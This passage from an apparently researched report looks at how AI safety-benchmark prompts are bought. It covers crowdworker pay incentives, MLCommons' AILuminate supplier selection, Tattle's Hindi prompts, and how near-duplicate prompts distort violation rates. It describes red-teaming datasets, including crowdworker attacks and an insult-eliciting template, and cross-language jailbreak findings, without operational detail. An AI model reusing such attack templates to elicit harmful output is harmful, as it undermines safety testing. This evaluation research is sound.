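Rules did better partly because a researcher had worked out the "correct" answers by applying those same rules. An annotator given the vague standard who thought that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail would be marked wrong. This objection applies less to the small effect of the bonus, but earning the bonus depended partly on luck, which weakened the incentive. An annotator who is right 75% of the time would pass a check of ten answers about half the time.

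### Why the results conflict

The size of the bonus explains part of the disagreement:

| Experiment | Base pay | Bonus | Bonus as a share of base pay | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues | $0.30 | $0.03 | 10% | Little or none in most schemes |
| Ho and colleagues, proofreading | $0.50 | $0.05 | 10% | None noticeable |
| Laux and colleagues | £4.50 | £3 | 67% | About 2 points, clear only with full rules |
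| Ho and colleagues, proofreading | $0.50 | $1 | 200% | 1.2 to 1.3 more mistakes found, out of 20 |
| Yin and colleagues | $0.01 | $0.04 to $0.32 | 400% to 3,200% | No difference between sizes |

A bonus worth a tenth of base pay is probably too small to be worth offering, and it may even do harm. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, students answered questions from IQ tests, and those offered a very small bonus did worse than those offered none. Yin and colleagues offered much larger bonuses, all at least four times the base pay. Ho and colleagues suspect that even the smallest of these was enough to get all the effort workers were willing to give. That is possible, but every worker was offered a bonus, so nobody can tell whether the bonuses all worked or all failed.

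It is harder to explain why a plain raise improved proofreading but not the sorting of traffic pictures. Ho and colleagues think the answer lies in what workers believe about rejection. In their model, a worker chooses the quality q that maximizes

p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost to the worker of producing that quality. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about the chance of receiving each payment. Suppose a proofreader values a minute at 10 cents and thinks one more minute would raise the chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%. If 50 cents is at stake, the extra minute adds only 7.5 cents to expected pay, so the proofreader stops. If $1.50 is at stake, it adds 22.5 cents, so the proofreader keeps reading. If the task is easier or the instructions are clearer, workers may already feel sure of acceptance,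 so a raise gives them no reason to do better.

The planet experiment, where workers could stop whenever they liked, provides some support for this. Many told Mao and colleagues that they had stopped because they were unsure of their work, and some feared a rejection that would damage their rating.

The design of the experiments suggests another explanation. Ho and colleagues let each worker do a given type of task only once, so nobody could respond to the raise by proofreading more articles. Any extra effort had to go into quality or somebody else's task. Mason and Watts let people continue, and those on higher pay did more. When a task can be repeated, doing more of it is an easy way to earn more, as the multitask model assumes. Like Ho and colleagues, Laux and colleagues fixed the amount of work, at 100 images each, and Yin and colleagues fixed it at two tasks. Workers offered bonuses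 in these fixed-work experiments therefore couldn't choose to earn more by doing more items instead, whereas prompt writers on piece rates could.

### What workers report about pay

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk and received 207 responses. They dropped 59 as spam or incomplete, although the survey paid about $15 an hour. The lowest pay the remaining 148 workers said they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour, with a median of $12. Both figures are far above the $5 or $6 an hour that the older experiments aimed for, even allowing for a decade of inflation. Very low pay therefore seems to drive many people away, though workers may well accept less than the minimum they state in a survey.

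When asked what makes them try harder, 73.0% of workers chose bonuses and 49.3% chose higher pay. Some added that a bonus motivates them only if they trust the requester to pay it. Even a generous bonus scheme may therefore do little at first for writers who have never seen a supplier pay a bonus.

Huang and colleagues also warn that very high pay attracts spammers and makes honest workers rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. Their evidence is thin, consisting of one worker's description of the rush and an earlier anecdote about cheating on overpaid tasks. The problem also depends on an open marketplace, where tasks go to whoever gets there first. If a supplier assigns each writer a share of the prompts, writers have no reason to race each other for tasks, and a high hourly wage should mainly bring in more applicants.

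### From checkable answers to safety prompts

Almost all the tasks in these experiments had answers that the researchers could check. They had planted the spelling mistakes and the planets themselves, and they knew which pictures matched. A safety prompt has no correct answer. A reviewer can check whether it belongs in its hazard category, and software can measure how far it lies from other prompts, but neither check establishes that it is a good test. A bonus for distance alone might simply teach writers to add irrelevant details. (Trials in which people wrote difficult questions for pay come closer to the problem, because a model's failure gives the buyer something to reward.)

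Each prompt must also differ from all the others, so the effort it requires depends on what colleagues have already written. The four-hundredth prompt about fraud is harder to write than the fourth, whereas a proofreader can find a mistake just as easily after a hundred other people have found it. The need for variety also makes the schemes that worked for Shaw and colleagues the wrong ones to copy. Agreement between two people makes a picture label more likely to be correct, but in prompt writing it means the buyer has paid for a duplicate, and rewarding writers for anticipating one another would produce more duplicates.

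The tasks that Ho and colleagues set were also short, taking under nine minutes on average, and the wheelchair survey took less than five. A supplier's writers may work on an order for weeks, which gives them time to discover what reviewers miss. It also gives goodwill more chance to affect their work. Gilchrist and colleagues hired people for three-hour jobs at $3 an hour and then unexpectedly raised the wage to $4. Those workers performed better than workers offered $4 from the start. In the short picture task that Ho and colleagues used, a surprise bonus worked no better than the same amount announced in advance.

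Most of the experiments also predate capable language models. In 2013 a worker could save effort only by doing the work badly, but a prompt writer can now have a model write the prompts. Time limits may make that more tempting.

In the planet study, people who were paid for each thing they marked marked more things and took less care, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to prompt writing. It fits the theory, and the two tasks share the feature that matters most, which is that the worker controls the count. Rewording a prompt saves a writer much more time than skimming a graph saves an annotator, so the damage from piece rates could be considerably larger than five percentage points. It could also be smaller, if writers take more pride in a prompt than annotators take in a mark on a graph.

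Buyers can test whether a bonus is likely to help rather than rely on analogy. Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at a fixed payment to see whether workers who spend longer produce better work. For prompts, the buyer could record the minutes spent on each one and have reviewers who do not know those times judge its originality. If prompts that took longer are no more original, a bonus is unlikely to help. If they are more original, a bonus may be worth trying, though the link could exist only because careful people work slowly.

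A randomized trial comparing per-item and hourly pay would be inexpensive. A supplier could randomly assign writers to $2 an item or $12 an hour, ask each for 50 prompts, and count the near-duplicates within each writer's work. If the share of near-duplicates typically varies by about 15 percentage points from writer to writer, detecting a drop from 30% to 20% would take about 36 writers in each group, by the usual standards of statistical power. At ten minutes a prompt, the 3,600 prompts would cost about $7,200 in writers' pay, and the buyer could still use the good ones.

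## Choosing suppliers: how the AILuminate prompts were bought

A buyer has to choose a supplier before most of the prompts exist, so it chooses on promises, past work and price. The AILuminate benchmark is the best-documented example. MLCommons, the consortium behind it, published its call for suppliers. Ghosh and colleagues described how MLCommons chose among the suppliers, and one of the smaller suppliers wrote a frank report about its own work.

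### The 2024 call

The call, MLCommons' *Prompt Generation Expression of Interest*, offered paid work in two sizes. A pilot was about 200 prompts, possibly in only one language and on one hazard. Full coverage required about 50,000 prompts in each of four languages (English, French, Simplified Chinese and Hindi), covering every type of user and all 13 hazards then on MLCommons' list. In both, about 80% of the prompts were to be simple requests from malicious or vulnerable users, and about 20% "generic adversarial" ones. Applications were due by 19 July and the finished work by 1 October.

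The schedule allowed 74 days from the close of applications for 200,000 prompts, including the time MLCommons needed to choose suppliers. If an original prompt takes ten minutes, writing them all would take about 80 people working full time for the whole period. Few firms could have done this by hand. Even before bids were compared, the size and schedule of the order therefore probably favoured bidders who planned to use templates, translation or language models.

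The call itself gives no sums, only a "smaller" budget for a pilot and a "bigger" one for full coverage, so it provides no way to work out a price per prompt. It refers bidders to a longer description for details and to a public list of questions and answers for clarifications.

MLCommons made it easy to apply. It said in its announcement that the form did not require a formal proposal and would only help it decide whom to contact for exploratory calls. It hoped to hear from organizations with expertise in different regions, languages, disciplines and hazards. A short form suits small specialist groups, which may not have staff to write long bids.

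### From 25 candidates to three suppliers

MLCommons found candidates through the call and through its own contacts, more than 25 in all. It invited six of them to submit a full proposal and attend an interview. Six MLCommons members then scored the proposals on five criteria:

- organizational strength and communication
- strength of the proposal
- previous work and expertise
- method
- cost

The scores went into a weighted average, and another member who did no scoring managed the process. After a second interview, MLCommons chose three core suppliers, who provided roughly equal numbers of prompts. It also invited several other organizations to run pilots for later versions.

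Keeping the manager apart from the scorers is a sensible precaution, but it does not deal with ties between bidders and the buyer, which are hard to avoid in a small field. *AI Risk & Reliability Prompt EOI*, the version of the call that MLCommons posted after it closed, lists Toloka, a data company that sold prompts for the benchmark, among the contributors to the working group. The list does not include dates or describe each organization's contribution, so it is not evidence of favouritism. Still, a bidder who has worked with the buyer will know better than an outsider what the buyer wants.

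Four of the five criteria concern the bidder or its plans, and the fifth is price. None measures actual prompts, though bidders may have included samples. Ghosh and colleagues do not give the weight of each criterion, so a reader cannot tell whether a low price could make up for a poor method. Public authorities in the European Union generally have to publish their award criteria and weights before bids arrive, but a private nonprofit does not.

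Grant programmes select recipients differently. The AI company Thinking Machines judges proposals for its *Safety Research Grants* on relevance, feasibility, and simplicity and generality. For evaluations, it also considers construct validity, or how well the proposed metrics capture what they are meant to measure. Cost is not one of the criteria. The AI Safety Fund's *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) caps budgets at $500,000 and projects at one year, applies a conflict-of-interest policy, and puts impact first among its criteria. Both programmes pay researchers to design a test, whereas MLCommons had already designed one and needed suppliers to write the prompts. Even so, a buyer of prompts could reasonably ask each bidder how it would show that its prompts test the right thing.

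### The specification and how it changed

The previous version of the benchmark, v0.5, had more than 43,000 prompts. MLCommons said the prompts combined fragments such as "make a bomb" with templates such as "I want to know how to" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). For v1.0, MLCommons required novel prompts, spread evenly over hazards and types of user. Suppliers could write a new prompt, called a seed, and generate variants of it, as long as the variants were not "essentially the same prompt". Suppliers who did this had to hand over the templates and explain them.

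The second half of that rule may be more useful than the first, because a buyer who has the templates can count the seeds, while people can disagree about whether two prompts are essentially the same.

Several terms in the final paper differ from those in the call:

| Term | Call, 2024 | Final paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | About 50,000 | 24,000 in two sets, plus a reserve |
| Hazards | 13 | 12 |
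| Mix of users | About 80% simple, 20% adversarial | Spread evenly over naive and knowledgeable users |
| Languages | English, French, Simplified Chinese and Hindi | English at first release, the others planned |

The call was an invitation, not a contract, so the parties may have agreed on some of these changes before prompt writing began. In *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*, a case study for prospective customers, Toloka says it delivered 12,000 prompts in English and 12,000 in French. If the other two core suppliers each delivered as many in English, MLCommons received about 36,000 English prompts, which would fit its statement that its suppliers generated more than twice the number it required.

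The change in the mix of users affects the score most. If a system gives a harmful response to 2% of simple requests and 10% of disguised ones, its violation rate would be 3.6% with the mix in the call and 6% with an even mix. AILuminate grades most systems by comparing them with a reference system that answers the same prompts, which cancels out part of the effect, but the raw percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the mix.

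### Two thousand prompts in Hindi

MLCommons let its core suppliers build the French, Hindi and Chinese sets using machine translation and human revision. It also paid for an alternative to this method for Hindi. Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organization that had already built datasets on online abuse, won a pilot to write 2,000 Hindi prompts, half about hate and half about sex-related crimes. Its final report, *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), describes the work in unusual detail.

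Tattle recruited 24 experts, including journalists, social workers, psychologists and researchers. Most had worked with Tattle before. They met online for six workshops of 60 to 90 minutes between 18 September and 15 October 2024, split into groups of six to eight, and wrote prompts in a shared document. Tattle paid them a fixed honorarium for each workshop they attended, however many prompts they wrote, and asked them to come to at least three. Because the subjects were distressing, it also set money aside for psychological support, which some of the experts used.

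The experts did not write all the prompts. Tattle's tables add up as follows:

| How the prompt came about | Hate | Sex-related crimes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert wrote all of it | 359 | 493 | 852 | 42% |
| Staff filled in a template | 419 | 357 | 776 | 39% |
| Staff wrote it, sometimes from a stereotype an expert had mentioned | 223 | 96 | 319 | 16% |
| Staff varied the punctuation or symbols of another prompt | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2% |
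| A language model wrote all of it | 0 | 17 | 17 | 1% |
| Total | 1,001 | 1,013 | 2,014 | 100% |

The experts supplied most of the templates. For the prompts about hate, Tattle's staff filled in the templates with slurs and derogatory phrases from existing datasets. For 83 of the prompts about sex-related crimes, the template was written with the help of the language model Llama 3.1.

This is a real example of the mismatch between two layers of payment, because the experts gained nothing by writing more prompts but Tattle had promised 2,000. If every expert attended three to six workshops, they spent a combined 72 to 216 hours there and averaged 4 to 12 complete prompts per hour each, including time for introductions and discussion. At that pace, the experts would have needed about 14 workshops, instead of six, to write everything. Tattle made up the difference with quicker methods and finished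 with just over 1,000 prompts in each category.

That is what the theory predicts, but a single project with no comparison group cannot confirm it. Besides helping Tattle reach the total, templates let it reuse an expert's knowledge of how people phrase hatred in Hindi. Paying experts for attendance also gave them time to talk, which produced some of the most useful material. Certain regional forms of caste-based sexual violence came up only after long discussion, for which a writer earning $2 a prompt would not have been paid.

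The experts also disagreed with parts of the specification. MLCommons' rules accept a response that only gives facts about a crime. The experts pointed out that in India it is illegal to reveal the identity of a victim of a sex-related crime or the sex of a child before birth, and Tattle included prompts that ask for such facts. A response that names a victim might still break the rules on privacy. A response that gives the sex of an unborn child may break none of the rules, in which case the prompt can only lower the violation rate. The definition Tattle worked from also covered prostitution, the main subject of 51 of its prompts, but the final standard does not mention it among its examples of sex-related crimes.

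MLCommons had told Tattle that it would assess the prompts for diversity, construct validity (here, whether they fit the hazard) and external validity (whether they are realistic). A Tattle staff member checked every prompt against the definition of its hazard. The experts did not review each other's prompts, which Tattle attributes to a lack of time and money. It suggests that in a more thorough project, an odd number of experts would review each prompt, presumably to avoid tied votes.

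To measure diversity, Tattle counted the hate prompts by the group they target: 228 target religion, 178 women, 135 LGBTQIA+ people and 131 caste. These counts show that the set does not concentrate on one group, but they cannot detect near-duplicates, because prompts made by filling one template with the names of twenty groups would also look very diverse.

### Tattle's criticism of another supplier

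MLCommons gave Tattle a sample of Hindi prompts from another supplier. Tattle concluded that the hate prompts were translations from American English. Several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India. Tattle also found the language too formal. It considered the prompts about sex-related crimes more relevant, but they left out many Indian practices, settings and relationships.

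Tattle had an interest in this conclusion because it was selling a different method. It knew which prompts were its own, and it gives neither the size of the sample nor the share of prompts with each fault. But MLCommons also lists machine translation and a "lay understanding" of Indian culture as known limitations of its core suppliers. MLCommons had permitted translation, so even if Tattle is right, the other supplier had not necessarily broken any rule, and the fault would lie at least partly in what MLCommons ordered.

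Ghosh and colleagues refer readers to a separate report for a comparison of the two sets of prompts. But the report they cite, *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), surveys how well language models handle Indian languages and deliberately leaves out safety datasets. Vaidya and colleagues do find that most existing tests of these abilities are direct translations from English, which they call a serious limitation. Most of them work at Tattle, and MLCommons paid for the report, so even if it had compared the prompts, the comparison would not have been independent.

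An independent comparison would start with random samples from both suppliers, covering the same hazards and types of user. The researchers would remove every sign of where each prompt came from, and Hindi speakers with no ties to either supplier would rate how realistic and relevant it is. If 60% of one supplier's prompts and 80% of the other's are relevant, about 80 prompts from each would normally be enough to detect the difference. The samples should include no more than one prompt per template, because ratings of prompts from the same template are not independent. The researchers would also have to run both sets on the same models and report what each set cost, because the better prompts may not be the better value.

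Other research suggests that translated prompts are useful but limited. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of a small, older model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe responses in English, but seven when the same requests were machine-translated into Hindi. The paper treats its results as a lower bound, citing evidence that safety filters designed around English perform much worse on prompts that writers have fully adapted to African languages.

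In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, reviewers checked 720 translated prompts and replaced only 28, including 4 of 100 in Hindi. They mainly checked whether each translation kept its meaning. A prompt about prejudice against Black Americans can pass that check and still be of little use for testing a chatbot in India.

MLCommons said that Tattle's prompts went into the v1.0 Hindi benchmark. In May 2025, however, MLCommons (2025) announced a partnership with the Indian trade association NASSCOM to develop Hindi benchmarks, and its later list of existing text benchmarks, in *Expanding AILuminate*, includes English, French and limited Chinese but no Hindi. That page also describes new text-and-image prompts for the Asia-Pacific region. MLCommons says these are "not simply translated from English" and that native speakers check them. MLCommons does not credit Tattle for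 the change, but the new specification addresses the problem Tattle described.

### Choosing when quality is hidden

The dispute about the Hindi prompts arose after MLCommons had chosen its suppliers. The underlying problem, which economists call adverse selection, differs from hidden action because it arises before the contract begins. Suppliers already differ in quality, and each knows more about its own quality than the buyer does.

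George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, is the classic account. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average car for sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers again.

The same could happen with prompts. Suppose a careful supplier spends $3 on an item that is worth $3.50 to the buyer, while a careless one spends $1 on an item worth $1.50. If half the suppliers are careful and the buyer cannot tell which, an item is worth $2.50 on average, so the buyer will offer no more than that. The careful suppliers cannot cover their costs, so they withdraw. The buyer is left with items worth $1.50, although a deal with a careful supplier at $3.25 would have made both sides better off. The buyer would offer $3 only if it believed that at least three quarters of the suppliers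 were careful.

Buyers are rarely this ignorant. MLCommons interviewed its finalists and considered their previous work, which favors suppliers with a good record. But a record is informative only if earlier customers found out how good the work was, and many safety test sets are private. Judging bids on cost can make the problem worse, because a bidder who plans to write many variations can quote a lower price.

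One remedy is to compare bids by the price of each distinct item:

price per distinct item = price per item / (1 − d)

Here d is the share of items that add nothing because another item already tests the same thing. (In a set made up entirely of pairs, d is 50%, not 100%, since one of each pair is worth keeping.) Suppose one supplier charges $2 an item and 40% of its items are surplus duplicates, while another charges $3 and has 5%:

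| | Cheaper supplier | Dearer supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price per item | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Surplus duplicates | 40% | 5% |
| Price per distinct item | $3.33 | $3.16 |
| Distinct items for $24,000 | 7,200 | 7,600 |

The supplier with the higher price is slightly better value. The gap widens when the buyer includes its own checking costs, because it has to check the duplicates too. At 20 cents an item for checking, the figures become $3.67 for the cheaper supplier and $3.37 for the other. But if only 30% of the cheaper supplier's items were duplicates, it would be much better value at $2.86, so the comparison depends on an accurate estimate of d.

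The buyer needs that estimate before signing and can naturally get it from a paid trial, but the trial has to be narrow. Suppose a supplier's writers have 1,000 ideas, spread evenly over 12 hazard categories, and pick one at random for each prompt. In a trial of 200 prompts across all the categories, only about 9% would repeat an earlier idea, compared with about 75% in an order for 4,000. The trial looks good because the writers have used only a small share of their ideas. If all 200 prompts had to be about one category, such as fraud, about 62% would be repeats, and the buyer would see the problem immediately.

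MLCommons' pilot option, with about 200 prompts on a single hazard, would have worked well as a trial for choosing suppliers. But it used its pilots to prepare for later versions of the benchmark, not to choose the core suppliers, and with less than eleven weeks between the closing date and delivery, it had little time for trials. No trial design can fully prevent a supplier from assigning its best writers to the trial and others to the main order.

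### Dividing the order among several suppliers

A buyer who cannot identify the best supplier can hire more than one. Different firms have different writers, sources and habits, so their combined prompts should vary more in style than those of any one firm. Each firm also needs fewer ideas, because the work is divided. For AILuminate's two English sets, each of the three suppliers had to write about 667 prompts per category instead of the 2,000 a single supplier would have needed. If one of the three delivers poor work, the buyer still has the other two thirds of the prompts. In an appendix on ways a benchmark can fail, Ghosh and colleagues list hiring vendors with different populations of writers as a safeguard against prompts with recognizable features that a developer could exploit.

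Using several suppliers also lets the buyer check their work against each other's. If one supplier's fraud prompts make a system fail 3% of the time and another's 9%, the buyer has a reason to read both batches. The buyer can also use the overlap between batches to get a rough idea of what is missing, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If two suppliers each deliver 300 distinct ideas about fraud and share 60 of them, the total number of ideas they could have produced is roughly 300 × 300 ÷ 60, or 1,500. This estimate is probably too low, because both suppliers will have thought of the obvious ideas first.

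The extra suppliers cost money because the buyer must negotiate three contracts, answer three sets of questions and make sure all three firms understand the hazard definitions the same way. The buyer may also pay more than once for the same idea, since no supplier can see what the others are writing.

How the buyer divides the order among suppliers matters even more. If each supplier writes only the categories it knows best, the buyer can't separate the effect of the supplier's style from that of the hazard. Suppose a system fails on 2% of plainly worded prompts and 6% of elaborate ones, whatever the subject. If a supplier with a plain style writes all the hate prompts and one with an elaborate style writes all the fraud prompts, the system will appear to fail three times as often on fraud. Its developer may then spend months trying to fix a difference that comes from the suppliers. If each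 supplier instead writes half the prompts in each category, the system fails on 4% of both.

MLCommons avoided this problem in English by spreading each core supplier's prompts evenly over the hazards. Ghosh and colleagues also plotted the prompts by supplier, on a map that places prompts with similar meanings close together. Such a map can show whether a supplier covers only part of the range, but not how much a supplier's style affects the score. To measure that, the buyer would have to compare violation rates between suppliers within each category.

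The supplier's effect is harder to separate from the hazard's in the Hindi prompts. Tattle covered only hate and sex-related crimes, with about 1,000 prompts in each, as many as a whole category in one of the English sets. If a system did worse on those two categories than on the other ten, the cause could be the hazards or that Tattle's experts wrote more natural Hindi. To tell which, an evaluator would have to score Tattle's prompts separately from the core suppliers' prompts in the same two categories.

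## Fixed quotas and near-duplicate prompts

A supplier that wins an order has to deliver the agreed number of items whether or not its writers have that many ideas. Suppose the contract requires 1,000 prompts about fraud, and the writers can think of only 100 distinct ones. The supplier could hire fraud investigators to think of more or ask the buyer to accept a smaller set, but it is much cheaper to turn each idea into ten prompts.

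### How one idea becomes ten prompts

The quickest way to fill a quota is to change one word in an existing prompt, such as the cause in a fake charity appeal. A one-sentence template with a slot for any of five formats, such as a letter or a text message, and another for any of eight good causes gives 40 prompts. Tattle's staff produced 39% of their Hindi set by filling in templates.

Paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the request. *SafetyFlow* automates this by having a language model rewrite each prompt in the voice of a random character, such as a teacher or a gambler, and in a random tone, such as angry or cheerful. It also puts every prompt into eight languages. Translation is especially convenient for suppliers when each language has its own quota. Under the 2024 call from MLCommons, a supplier could have written 50,000 prompts and translated them into three other languages.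 This adds no repetition within any one language, but the requests do repeat if the buyer combines the languages in a single score.

### The insult template in Anthropic's dataset

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on its own experimental language models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 324 crowdworkers in the US wrote them. Workers chatted with a model, tried to make it say something harmful, and rated their own success. Their instructions were to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack.

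Of the workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations they completed. They could finish at least two sets of five an hour, earning at least $15, California's minimum wage at the time. The other 17 came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and earned $20 an hour. Workers could do more sets, and some did many. About 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each. The rest averaged fewer than 30.

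Some crowdworkers reused the template "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". Filling it in with 20 groups of people and 26 letters would produce 520 attacks, worth $780 at the lowest rate. Ganguli and colleagues call this data low-quality and blame the incentives, since people on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing more tasks in the same time.

The multitask model predicts this repetition, and here the workers were writing attacks on an AI model rather than labelling pictures. But Ganguli and colleagues did not test their explanation by varying the pay. They paid two groups differently, but the groups came from different websites, and the paper does not compare how often each group repeated itself. It also does not count the attacks that used the template. Nor does it mention a quota for individual workers, so the case is better evidence about paying for each block of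 tasks than about delivery quotas. The repetition does not seem to have spoiled the main results, on which kinds of model were hardest to attack. Those results held up when the researchers controlled for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill.

### Repetition by design

A test set can also be repetitive by design. MLCommons' earlier benchmark, AI Safety v0.5, contains 43,090 prompts. Safety experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, two other experts checked each one, and 32 templates turned the fragments into full prompts (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*). The fragment "run an online scam" became a request for instructions, a request for an opinion, a confession and so on. These prompts are not all near-duplicates, because a system might refuse to explain a scam but still encourage someone who plans one.

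The experts wrote 100 fragments about sex-related crimes and 100 about hate. The sex-related crime fragments produced 2,050 prompts and the hate fragments 27,250, because the hate templates also had a slot for the targeted group. Hate therefore made up 63% of the benchmark. Vidgen and colleagues say they used variations to test robustness, and they admit that the method "is highly scalable but lacks diversity". They graded each hazard separately and used the worst grade as the overall one, so the number of hate prompts could not dominate the overall grade.

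### Near-duplicates in public safety sets

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured repetition in two widely used public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. They scored the similarity of every pair of prompts and counted the prompts with at least one close match. At a similarity of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had a match. At 0.99, where prompts are almost exact copies, more than 11% had one.

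Golchin and Wetter know of no universally accepted threshold for near-duplicates, so they ran the same check on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16%, compared with 3.5% in its mathematics sample. The duplicate percentages count every member of a matching group, so the share of surplus items is smaller. Golchin and Wetter work at Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers, but the sets are public and anyone can repeat the check.

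*SafetyFlow* found that 40% of the prompts in AIR-Bench and around 30% in each of three other public benchmarks were redundant. It compared prompts across datasets, so its figures include prompts borrowed from other datasets as well as those repeated within one.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, collected 200 questions from public sources to measure how harmful models' answers about chemistry and biology are, and counted 38 of them as redundant. All 38 came from one set of questions about laboratory protocols, in which the largest group of near-duplicates had 12 members. These measurements don't cover who wrote the items or what they were paid, so they show that repetition is common but not why.

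### How repetition reduces precision

Because near-duplicates tend to pass or fail together, they make a violation rate less precise. Survey statisticians have long had a measure for this loss, the design effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety prompts made from templates and paraphrases:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

A family is a group of items that come from the same idea, and m is the number of items in each family. The correlation within families, ρ, is 1 if all items in a family always pass or fail together and 0 if the result for one item doesn't help predict the others. The effective sample size is the total number of items divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

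In the fraud example, the supplier delivers 100 families of ten. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, and the 1,000 prompts are worth about 156 independent ones. For a system with a violation rate of 5%, the standard error grows from 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. The usual 95% range then runs from about 1.6% to 8.4%, instead of from 3.6% to 6.4%. Other values of ρ give these results:

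| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error of a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.69 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.95 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 | 1.33 points |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 156 | 1.74 points |
| 1 | 10.0 | 100 | 2.18 points |

Buying more variants of the same prompts barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 families of ten prompts and a ρ of 0.6, the effective sample size is 156. If the supplier doubles every family to twenty, the buyer pays for another 1,000 prompts and the effective sample size rises to only 161. If those 1,000 prompts instead formed 100 new families of ten, it would double to about 312.

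Near-duplicate prompts also make a perfect score weaker evidence of safety. A system with a true violation rate of 1% has about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000 independent prompts without a violation. If the prompts are instead 100 families of ten near-duplicates, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 within each family, the chance is about 9% under the beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for correlated items.

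The value of 0.6 is an assumption. Kaur uses 0.1 as an illustration, and reports that none of nine public safety disclosures from leading developers included enough information to calculate ρ. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, measured ρ at 0.258. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each, and the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. But those were repeated answers to identical prompts on a harmless subject, so ρ for reworded safety prompts could easily be higher or lower.

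Analysts who know which items belong to the same family do not have to guess ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations from the average within each family before squaring them. The error bars then widen when items in the same family fail together.

Real families also differ in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the average family size a reasonable substitute for m, but it can give a badly wrong result when a few families are much larger than the rest. Jin and colleagues' 200 questions form 162 families, with an average size of 1.23. If the members of a family always pass or fail together, using this average implies that the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 1.11, the correction Jin and colleagues give. That factor is correct if each family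 counts once. In a plain average over all 200 questions, however, the family of 12 counts twelve times, and the correct factor is 1.56.

### How repetition shifts the score

Repetition also pulls the score towards the system's result on the repeated prompts. If a system never violates the rules on the insult template but does on 6% of other prompts, its violation rate will be 3% on a set that is half insult template. *Chain of Risk* (2026), which pooled prompts from seven public sources, removed near-duplicates partly because repeated attack templates could give some sources or styles of attack too much weight.

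Counting every prompt equally, rather than every category, can raise or lower the overall rate, though sometimes the difference is trivial. In v0.5, the reference model's rate on the huge hate category was 1.3%, close to its average elsewhere, so the overall rate is 1.2% when weighted by prompt and 1.1% when weighted by category.

Jin and colleagues' data contain a larger shift. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to give a usable answer to 46 of 200 questions (23.0%), either because it refused or because a filter stopped it. Counting each family of near-duplicates once raised the figure to 46 of 162 (28.4%), which means that the model answered every repeated question. Jin and colleagues write that duplication does not shift such averages in expectation, but this holds only if the repeated questions are typical of the rest. The ranking of the 12 models did not change.

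*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares counting each family once with two other ways to weight the tasks used by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. A family of 100 tasks can count as much as 100 single tasks or as one. METR's own compromise divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so the family counts as much as ten. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) uses the same compromise for METR's 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families. To find the margin of error, it redraws whole families at random 1,000 times instead of single tasks.

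### Finding near-duplicates

All these corrections require someone to know which items belong together. If the supplier has not labelled the families, the buyer has to reconstruct them with software, since a reviewer who reads a sample will rarely see both members of a pair. Three methods are common:

| Method | Finds | Misses | Wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Copies | Any change in wording | Almost nothing |
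| Shared word sequences | Small edits to longer prompts | Paraphrases, translations, and word swaps in short prompts | Different requests inside the same long disguise |
| Embedding similarity | Many paraphrases | The same request in a very different disguise | Different requests on the same subject |

Exact matching misses many near-duplicate prompts. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that, of 13,197 real user prompts, 5.81% were duplicates by exact match and 31.32% by shared word sequences.

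The usual measure of shared sequences is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences two texts share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. The prompts "write a fake charity appeal for flood victims" and "write a fake charity appeal for war orphans" each have six three-word sequences and share four, so their similarity is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. Typical thresholds for flagging duplicates are between 0.7 and 0.95, so a filter would keep both prompts even though they are nearly identical. Long prompts can be flagged as duplicates even when their requests differ. If two prompts wrap different eight-word requests in the same 200-word disguise, their similarity is about 0.93, although one may concern fraud and the other poison.

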